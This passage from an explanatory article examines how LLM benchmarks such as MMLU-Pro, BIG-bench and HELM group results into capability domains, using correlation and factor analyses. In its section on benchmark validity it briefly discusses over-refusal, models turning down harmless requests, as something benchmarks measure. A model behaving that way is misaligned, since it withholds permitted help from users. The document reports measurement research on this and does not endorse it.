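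Scores can differ widely even within one of the eight areas. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from late 2025, on three branches of physics. The models effectively reached the maximum score in quantum mechanics, while electromagnetism remained the hardest.

### Fourteen categories in MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because MMLU had become too easy. They merged its 57 subjects into 14 categories to focus on key areas of knowledge and reduce redundancy. Judging by the question counts, they split MMLU's humanities area exactly into law, philosophy and history. These categories started with 1,763, 2,012 and 930 questions, which add up to the original area's 4,705.

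Wang and colleagues changed the questions as well as the grouping, so regrouping alone may not explain a change in a model's profile. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed each question that more than four answered correctly. This took out 42% of questions overall, but 60% in business, 57% in history and only 16% in mathematics. They also raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and added questions from a website of STEM problems and two existing datasets.

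The additions were just as uneven as the removals. Law, history, philosophy and health contain only questions from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions are new. Engineering grew from 1% of the questions to 8%, while the old humanities categories (law, history and philosophy) together shrank from 34% to 16%. An average over all questions therefore gives the humanities about half their previous weight.

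Engineering and law became the categories where models consistently did worst. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the new questions, which require long derivations and multi-step calculations. They think law became harder because of the extra answer options. Neither explanation has much to do with how the 57 subjects were merged.

The published scores for six of the 14 categories show how merging categories further would change the profile. Wang and colleagues describe mathematics, physics and engineering as focused on reasoning, and history, law and psychology as heavy on knowledge. The averages and gaps below are calculated from the published scores, with each category weighted equally.

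| | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Range across six categories | 42.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Average of the three reasoning categories | 53.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the three knowledge categories | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| Gap between the two averages | 12.5 points | 1.8 points |

GPT-4o seems almost perfectly even when its scores are grouped into reasoning and knowledge, which differ by only 1.8 points. But its scores vary widely within knowledge, from 79.2% in psychology to 51.0% in law. The apparent progress since GPT-4-Turbo also depends on the grouping, because the gap between reasoning and knowledge fell by 86% while the range across six categories fell by only a third. Weighting by questions instead of categories would widen GPT-4o's gap between reasoning and knowledge to 5.9 points, because law has nearly three times as many questions as history.

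A category can also keep its name while its contents change. *MMLU-CF* (2024) presents another rebuilt version of MMLU, designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. GPT-4o again leads, but models do worst in computer science, not in engineering or law. *MMLU-CF* attributes this to the need to understand code as well as the basics of the subject. Anyone claiming that a model is weak or strong in computer science therefore needs to name the benchmark used.

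### Faulty questions in a few subjects

Some apparent weaknesses are defects in the test. Gema, Leang and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each of these questions as sound or as having one of five kinds of error, such as an unclear question, several correct options or a wrong answer key.

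Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, with the errors concentrated in a few subjects. They found problems in 57 of the 100 virology questions and none in nine other subjects, including philosophy and college physics. Wrong answer keys are even more concentrated, affecting 33% of questions in virology, 21% in college chemistry and no more than 6% in any other subject. Some of the wrong keys in those two subjects seem to come from mistakes in extracting questions from the original textbooks and exams.

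A model that knows virology well will lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong, so its profile will show a weakness it doesn't have. For the five subjects with the most errors, Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on all questions with those on only the questions without errors. The last row is calculated from these scores.

| Subject | Questions with errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all → sound | GPT-4o, all → sound |
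|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | 60% → 91% | 60% → 91% |
| Logical fallacies | 26% | 93% → 96% | 88% → 99% |
| College chemistry | 25% | 59% → 73% | 61% → 71% |
| Professional law | 18% | 75% → 77% | 72% → 70% |
| Human sexuality | 17% | 94% → 98% | 91% → 96% |
| Standard deviation | | 15.2 → 10.1 points | 13.1 → 12.4 points |

Removing the faulty questions cuts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's spread by a third. GPT-4o's spread hardly changes, but virology moves from its weakest of the five subjects to the middle, and professional law becomes its weakest. Only 43 sound virology questions remain, so the 91% virology score has a standard error of about 4 points.

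Two other changes in the same comparison are too large to come from removing faulty questions. In human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 37% to 94% and GPT-4 falls from 91% to 43%. If a model answers 37 of 100 questions correctly, removing 17 questions can raise its score to 45% at most. If it answers 91 correctly, removing 17 can't lower its score below 89%. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results, perhaps how the models were run or how their answers were extracted, so the rankings that Gema and colleagues report for this subject deserve little weight.

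The virology problem has little effect on the averages for the four areas. Virology accounts for 166 of the 3,107 questions in "Other", so correcting a virology score from 60% to 91% would raise that area's average by only 1.7 points. Averaging over a broad area limits how much a few flawed subjects can distort a profile, but also makes those subjects harder to notice.

### A cultural division across subjects

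MMLU's questions can also be grouped by the cultural knowledge they require. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to review 50 questions from each subject. At least three people reviewed each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them said it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) met this threshold. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture.

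Singh and colleagues also increased the number of areas from four to six by giving medical and business subjects their own areas. This took seven medical and four business subjects out of "Other", leaving it with only two. The new division by culture overlaps heavily with the areas.

| | Share of all reviewed questions | Share of culturally sensitive questions | Share of the remaining questions |
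|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 22.8% | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 21.1% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| STEM | 33.3% | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Medical | 12.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |

Comparing culturally sensitive questions with the rest therefore partly means comparing the humanities with STEM. Across 14 models, average accuracy was higher on the culturally sensitive questions, which one might expect to be harder, especially in translation. Singh and colleagues explain that these questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models tend to do better.

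The difference reversed in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each type per language, where accuracy was lower on the culturally sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two types. But equal numbers alone wouldn't change either average, so the reversal must have come from the selection of questions or from the different sets of models and languages in the two comparisons. The safest way to isolate the effect of culture would be to compare the two types within each subject, but this isn't possible for world religions and moral scenarios, where every reviewed question was culturally sensitive.

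### Overlapping keywords in BIG-bench

Every MMLU subject belongs to exactly one area, but BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, has no such rule. Its many contributors labelled their own tasks with keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual", and often gave a task several. A task about the logic of a joke could count towards both humour and logical reasoning.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* classifies 210 BIG-bench tasks by how performance changes with model size. It calls a task emergent if smaller models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. The number of emergent tasks for each keyword mostly reflects how common the keyword is, so the paper instead compares the percentage of each keyword's tasks that are emergent. By that measure, analogical reasoning ranks among the highest, while arithmetic and mathematics rank fairly low.

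Percentages are sensitive to single results, since most keywords have fewer than 20 tasks. In visual reasoning, for example, no model beat chance on 8 of 13 tasks, or 62%. If the result on one of those tasks were reversed, that figure would change by about 8 percentage points. If that task also had three other keywords, their percentages would change too.

Overlap between domains can change the measured spread. Suppose a model scores 90, 70, 50 and 30 on four tasks. The first three have the keyword "language" and the last three have "reasoning", so the two middle tasks belong to both domains. There are at least three ways to calculate the domain averages.

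| Treatment of the two shared tasks | Language | Reasoning | Between-domain SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each in full in both domains | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Count half of each in both domains | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| Assign the 70 to language and the 50 to reasoning | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The standard deviation doubles from the first row to the last, although the model and its four scores are the same in every row. Swapping the groups of the middle tasks would return the standard deviation to 10.

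The effect of counting shared tasks in full has a simple form. Suppose two domains have equal numbers of tasks and a share s of each domain's tasks also belongs to the other. Let c be the average score on the shared tasks, and a₁ and a₂ the averages on the tasks that belong only to the first or second domain. The domain averages are

x̄₁ = s·c + (1 − s)·a₁

x̄₂ = s·c + (1 − s)·a₂

and the gap between them is

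x̄₁ − x̄₂ = (1 − s)(a₁ − a₂)

Scores on the shared tasks cancel out. In the example, s = 2/3, a₁ = 90 and a₂ = 30, so the gap is 60/3 = 20 points. If contributors give each task more tags, the same model will usually look more even, because s is larger.

When domains overlap, the between-domain and within-domain variances no longer add up to the variance of the tasks. The four tasks have a variance of 500, but the variance between the domains (100) and within them (266.7) adds up to 366.7. That is the variance of a six-entry list in which the two middle tasks appear twice. Anyone reporting the share of variation between BIG-bench keywords therefore has to specify how they count tasks with several keywords.

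BIG-bench tasks can also be grouped without the contributors' keywords. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) trained a small neural network to predict BIG-bench results and grouped tasks by the representations the network learned. The aim was to pick a small, informative subset of tasks, and the groups need not match human categories such as mathematics or common sense.

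### HELM's tasks, texts and speakers

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, came from a large team at Stanford University. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, started with a list of what they would ideally test and then chose benchmarks to cover part of it. They call each test a scenario and define it by three features:

- the task, such as answering questions or summarising
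- the domain, in the sense of what kind of text it is, who wrote it or is its subject, and when it was written
- the language or dialect

Liang and colleagues chose their tasks by starting with the subject tracks of a major conference on language processing. They removed tracks that didn't suit English text models or that ordinary users would rarely use directly. Five tasks remained, and they added miscellaneous text classification as a sixth. Listing all possible domains was harder, so they tried to vary the texts when choosing datasets.

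HELM has 16 core scenarios across six tasks: nine for question answering, two each for information retrieval and summarisation, and one for each of the other three tasks. Averaging over scenarios therefore gives question answering 56% of the weight, while averaging over tasks gives it 17%. A further 26 scenarios form seven "targeted evaluations", which cover language, knowledge, reasoning, memorisation and copyright, disinformation, bias and toxicity. These categories overlap with the six tasks. For example, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is a core question-answering scenario, but Liang and colleagues also discuss its results under knowledge.

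Four HELM scores for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model and the most accurate of the 30 models in the study, show how much the choice of axis matters. It scored 74.4% on NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts), 62.0% on TruthfulQA, 35.0% on GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and 89.5% on BBQ (questions designed to reveal social biases). The groupings below are illustrations, not HELM's own profiles.

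| Basis for grouping | Domain scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Question answering 65.2% | 0 |
| Form of the answer | Multiple choice 75.8%, written answer 54.7% | 21.1 points |
| What the questions test | Reading 74.4%, knowledge 62.0%, reasoning 35.0%, bias 89.5% | 54.5 points |

All four benchmarks ask questions, so a grouping by task has only one domain and no spread at all. A grouping by what the questions test gives each benchmark its own domain and the maximum spread. (The four scores are not strictly comparable, since NarrativeQA gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.)

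Grouping results by who wrote the text can expose differences that all of these groupings would miss. Liang and colleagues measured how well models predict tweets, using the average number of bits needed to encode each byte, where lower is better. Meta's OPT needed 1.506 bits for White English and 2.114 for African American English, or 40% more. A profile by task would put both figures in the same domain, language modelling.

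The choice of metric also affects measured unevenness. OPT was also tested on detecting toxic online comments, and its standard accuracy was 51.3% on comments mentioning Black people and 50.8% on comments mentioning White people. Liang and colleagues then made small changes to the text, such as typing errors, and counted a comment as correct only if the model got every version right. Accuracy dropped to 8.8% and 24.3% respectively, making the model nearly three times as accurate on comments mentioning White people.

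When two features of a test vary together, its scores can't show which one causes a weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports such a case in electrical and computer engineering. Grok 4 scored 57.9% in electronics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6%, while all four models in the study scored between 80% and 87% in subjects with mostly textual questions, such as algorithm design. All 38 electronics questions included a figure, so the same scores would show a weakness in electronics if grouped by subject and a weakness in reading figures if grouped by format. Separating the two would require electronics questions without figures, which the exams didn't include.

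### The empty cells

HELM describes each scenario by its task, text, speaker, period and language. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that most combinations of these features have no scenario. They tried to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, but not every combination, which would have taken far more datasets and computing time. Two scenarios they give as examples, questions about doctors' clinical notes and toxicity detection in Arabic tweets from Egypt, are not among the 16 core scenarios.

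All of HELM's core scenarios are in English, so a profile based on them can't show whether a model is weaker in Arabic or Swahili. They also leave out dialogue and text by elderly speakers, for which Liang and colleagues knew of few if any datasets. Even for these scenarios, HELM measures only 98 of the 112 possible combinations of seven metric types and 16 scenarios.

Other cells contain a single dataset. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM as far ahead of standard practice, but points out that its only test of sentiment analysis uses English film reviews. A model could do well on these and badly on complaints to a bank. If it scores higher on sentiment than on summarisation, it may be better at judging sentiment, or film reviews may just be easy to judge.

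## Whether named domains match the way models differ: correlation and factor studies

One model's scores can't show whether "reasoning" or "sentiment analysis" is a single ability, but scores from many models provide some evidence. If the models that do best on one reasoning benchmark also do best on other reasoning benchmarks, and less reliably on knowledge benchmarks, the two names correspond to a real difference between models. If the same models lead on every benchmark, the names add little information about how models differ. Researchers have looked for such patterns with correlations and with factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores with a few underlying dimensions. Both methods compare models with one another, so neither measures how uneven a single model is.

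### Perfect correlation with a wide spread

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. Suppose three models have these scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 50 |

C scores highest and A lowest in both mathematics and law, so the rank correlation between the two subjects is 1, the highest possible. Yet every model is far better at mathematics. If A, B and C are successive generations of one model, the gap between mathematics and law has grown from 30 points to 50, which the correlation does not show.

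The reverse can also happen. If the three models score 70, 71 and 72 in mathematics and 72, 71 and 70 in law, the correlation is −1, but no model's two scores differ by more than 2 points.

The reason is easier to see if we split each score into parts:

x_ij = m_j + b_j·g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is model i's score in domain j, m_j is the average of all models in that domain, and g_i is the model's general level. The domain's score rises by b_j points for each unit of g, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that model in that domain. In the table, m is 70 for mathematics and 30 for law, b is 20 and 10, g is −1, 0 and 1, and e is always zero. The gap between the two domains is then

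(m₁ − m₂) + (b₁ − b₂)·g_i = 40 + 10·g_i

A correlation compares each model with the average model, which removes m₁ and m₂ and so the 40-point difference that all three models share. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues keeps that difference because it compares models with people, not with other models. Correlations can therefore help decide which domains to name separately, but they can't replace a measure of spread.

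### Knowledge and reasoning

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method psychologists have used since the 1950s. Under this method, scores on two tests of the same trait should correlate with each other (convergence) and correlate less with scores on tests of other traits (discrimination).

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and assigned each benchmark to one of 11 concepts. The 17 capability benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. The main analyses leave out four benchmarks on which the best model hardly beat the median one and four on which the format of models' answers distorted the rankings.

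Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation across models for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks often did not, and many correlations within bias, refusal and safety detection were close to zero or negative. They point out that this doesn't prove those benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may cover several unrelated behaviours.

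The capability concepts mostly failed the second test, because a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks for the same concept did. Summarisation was the only concept whose benchmarks ranked models differently from the rest.

In a further test, Desai and colleagues used answers to individual questions. They fitted a statistical model in which each language model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, then used it to predict which of a held-back fifth of the answers were correct. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a version that gave each language model a single ability with one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. The table shows the average improvement in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen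 correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helps less when one tests knowledge and the other tests reasoning than when both test reasoning. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ more from each other than from knowledge benchmarks.

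The largest gain is for refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A statistical model with a single ability that improves both scores can't represent this inverse relationship, so part of the 0.062 may come from that limitation. A single scale from permissive to cautious might describe both concepts quite well.

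A model can still be better at knowledge than at reasoning, or the reverse. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4-Turbo was clearly weaker in reasoning than in knowledge and GPT-4o was not, yet GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo in both groups of categories.

### The effect of answer format

How a benchmark collects and scores answers can predict its correlation with other benchmarks better than the concept it tests. Desai and colleagues examined the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which use three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by another language model. They used a regression to test how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only by whether a model graded the answers, the coefficient for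 format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

These coefficients come from only three of the 11 concepts. Many refusal benchmarks also use a model as the grader, so the regression can't cleanly separate concept from format. But one refusal benchmark uses multiple choice, and its rankings clustered with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with those of the free-answer refusal tests.

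Similarly, among bias benchmarks, the gender and race versions of one benchmark agreed more closely than two different benchmarks that both covered gender. In a capability profile, if coding answers are checked automatically but a model grades the writing, part of any difference between the two domains may also be due to the grading.

Some benchmarks may be in the wrong domain. The questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, are about ambiguous social situations, and the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A model can fail because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report for a new model, but Desai and colleagues found that it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to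 0.23).

Moving BBQ from bias to reasoning can change a model's profile a great deal. Text-davinci-002's four HELM scores, grouped earlier by what the questions test, ran from 35.0% for reasoning to 89.5% for bias, a range of 54.5 points. Counting BBQ as a reasoning benchmark averages those two scores to 62.3% and reduces the range to 12.4 points. The correlations arguably support the move, but the resulting profile no longer shows the model's best and worst scores.

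The 53 models range from very small systems to some of the largest, so differences in general ability probably account for much of the agreement between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, but they repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and report that the findings held in both groups.

### Agreement within and between categories

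Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one passage and 15 in another. Its method note also lists the two medians in the opposite order, probably by mistake, since its main text describes the correlation within categories as the higher one.)

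Category names therefore give only a little information. Among 20 models, a model's ranks on two benchmarks typically differ by 3.7 places if the benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and by 4.6 if they correlate at 0.68, a gap of less than one place.

Both medians are also uncertain. Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. If two benchmarks rank five models identically except for two neighbours that are swapped, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.9, a change nearly as large as the difference between 0.79 and 0.68.

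The range of release dates is a bigger problem. Suppose two old models score 20 and 40 in mathematics and 40 and 20 in law, while two new ones score 70 and 90 in mathematics and 90 and 70 in law. Within each generation the correlation is −1, because the model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in law. Across all four models it is about 0.72, because both new models beat both old ones in both subjects. One Epoch AI benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

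### Principal components and factors

Fifteen benchmarks give 105 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. It first expresses each score in standard deviations from that benchmark's average across models. The first component is the weighted sum of these standardized scores that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

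If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

r + (1 − r)/K

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r = 0.7, the first principal component explains 85% of the variance with two benchmarks, 76% with five and 73% with ten. A short list therefore makes a general component look stronger, even if the benchmarks are no more closely correlated. With K unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 1/K, or somewhat more when there are few models.

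Factor analysis is similar, but it divides each benchmark's variance into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part unique to it, which includes noise. The factors explain only the shared part. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly the benchmark is related to a factor, and researchers usually name a factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than one average benchmark. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. It shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times and keeps only components larger than nearly all those from the shuffled data.

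The two rules can disagree about the same scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second component with an eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep this component, but parallel analysis rejects it because shuffled data reached 1.92 in one case out of 20.

### From one factor to eight

Published studies have found between one and eight factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found mainly one in 2024.

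Later studies of newer models have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer list of tasks but left out models designed for extended reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight factors.

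| Study | Models | Tasks or benchmarks | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Mainly one | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | One dominant, up to three above chance | Almost 70% for the first |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight | At least 85% for all eight |

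(The figures for Ilić and Gignac are as Krakauer reports them.)

The eight factors don't necessarily contradict the other results. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance. They describe the result as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They also used a language model to grade 19 of the 44 tasks. Given what Desai and colleagues found about such graders, some of the eight factors may partly reflect the scoring method.

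The factors often do not match familiar domains. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but Maimon and colleagues found them on different factors, which they labelled graduate-level reasoning and long-document comprehension. A test of paraphrases in news articles and a test of legal contracts shared a factor. Grouping these tasks by format or subject would have produced different domains.

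A single model can also have large gaps even when there is a strong general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models several versions of a spatial search task from neuropsychology. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it was given only a picture of the boxes to be searched, and 0.989 when it was also given a text description that added no new information. The ten benchmarks behind the 75% factor would not have revealed this weakness.

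### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics.

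The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agents and coding. Domains called "agentic work" and "vision and advanced mathematics" would separate these models better than "reasoning" and "knowledge".

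A high score on the second component means that a model did better on the agent tests, and worse on the others, than expected from its general level. This component must have both positive and negative weights because the first component's weights are all positive and the method requires the two to be at right angles. The negative weights therefore do not mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics in absolute terms.

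Missing data weaken the result further. Many models had no score on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. Such estimates tend to make models look more alike than they are, which may have strengthened the general component and weakened the smaller ones.

### A general factor that changes over time

Krakauer asked whether the general factor stays equally strong as new models appear. The main dataset contains 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. For the comparison over time, Krakauer used the four benchmarks with the best coverage: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a coding test (HumanEval).

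| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training ever larger models on more data, and later specialised in areas such as extended reasoning and coding. If this is right, named domains would now distinguish models better than in 2023.

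There are too few models to establish this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component still reached 64% in one case out of 20. With four models, chance would produce a share that large more often, so the last row is compatible with there being no general factor. Krakauer accepts that the last period can't support a statistical conclusion.

The decline from 92% to 80% is based on somewhat more data, and a version with five benchmarks shows a similar fall, from 92% to 77%. But each of those two figures comes from only seven models, and Krakauer did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. By 2024, leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. The remaining differences between models were small and noisy, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

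Release dates explain part of the general factor, but not most of it. Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each of the five benchmarks, leaving how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all correlations remained positive.

Krakauer then removed the general factor. In what remained, MATH (competition mathematics) correlated with GPQA (graduate-level science) at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) correlated with HumanEval (coding) at 0.53. GSM8K and GPQA correlated at −0.80. A "mathematics" domain containing both GSM8K and MATH would therefore average two benchmarks with different correlation patterns.

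Arithmetic explains the negative correlations more simply than the trade-off Krakauer proposes, in which strength in one area comes at the expense of another. Once we subtract a factor with nearly equal weights on K benchmarks, each model's remainders add up to almost zero, so the correlations between benchmarks' remainders must average about −1/(K − 1). For five benchmarks that is −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The average would be negative even without a trade-off, but it is still informative to see which benchmarks rise and fall together after the subtraction.

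### Six structures and a random control

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) specified several possible structures in advance and compared how well each fitted the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and tests of instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning about stories, and a mix of hard tasks.

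| Structure | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
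| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Lower is better for the first and last columns of figures, and higher is better for AUC. The fit to the correlations is worst when the benchmarks are treated as six unrelated abilities, as a table of separate scores implicitly does. The last structure fits the correlations best but predicts held-out answers much worse, a sign that it overfits the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on all three measures.

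The good fit of a structure with a specific ability for each benchmark doesn't show that the six benchmark names describe real groups. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, keeping the number from each benchmark the same, and fitted the structures again. The flexible ones still fitted well, even though the shuffled groups had no common subject. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark membership explains only part of what remains after removing the general ability.

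Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Copies tend to share their base model's mistakes, so results on different questions may be correlated for reasons that have little to do with ability. Hardy and colleagues adjust for the contributor of each model in later parts of their analysis, but not in this comparison of structures.

The general ability was closely related to the number of parameters, a common measure of a model's size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns used data from the same leaderboard to build an alternative statistical model, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the statistical model fitted better on measures that penalise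 complexity. If Kearns is right, the dominant factor reflects the mix of small and large AI models in a sample more than it reflects how narrow abilities relate to one another.

### Chess puzzles and paid work

Researchers can also group benchmarks by how models score on them, then compare those groups with the named domains. An exploratory analysis of Epoch AI's data in 2026 did this for 27 benchmarks, using three clustering methods. The clearest solution had four groups, one of which combined chess puzzles with tests of software repair, website building, command-line work and tasks from paid occupations. All three methods put chess in that group. This may be because chess and long work tasks both require planning several steps ahead, but nobody has tested this explanation.

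Another group combined science questions and competition mathematics with GeoGuessr, a game where players work out where a photograph was taken. A third combined fact-finding, factual recall and creative writing. The last mixed difficult benchmarks with no obvious theme.

The groups are fragile because most models have taken only a few of the tests. The first attempt filled in missing scores with an average, which made benchmarks cluster by which models had taken them, and so mostly by release date rather than content. The final version measured the distance between two benchmarks using only the models that had taken both. This required dropping 23 of the original 50 benchmarks, and some of the remaining pairs still had very few models in common. One of the 27 remaining benchmarks was Epoch AI's own overall index, which is calculated from many of the others.

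The placement of chess is therefore a hypothesis worth testing on a complete set of scores. A taxonomy that moved chess from "games" to "professional work" on this evidence alone would probably need to be revised.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Establishing that a general factor exists would not explain why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many independent abilities each require their own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

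Under the deep explanation, a domain that nobody measures or trains for should improve along with the rest, but under the contingent one, it could stay far behind while scores on every published benchmark rise. A general factor among popular benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that models are becoming more even on tasks those benchmarks don't cover.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, but not conclusively, since such training might generalise well to other tasks.

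*AI Cartography* provides some further support. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark, but worse on the one specific to reasoning about stories. They observed this association across models that other people had built, rather than running an experiment, and they measured both specific abilities relative to the general one.

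A more direct test would be to check whether an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on follows the general factor. Epoch AI sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know its training data, and benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention.

Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such a test with a picture version of Raven's matrices, which test abstract reasoning. Its correlation with the average of 11 standard benchmarks was only 0.09. That looks contingent, but they tested only ten models, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68. Their overall score, which combines the matrices with two other tests, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average.

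### The choice of models and benchmarks

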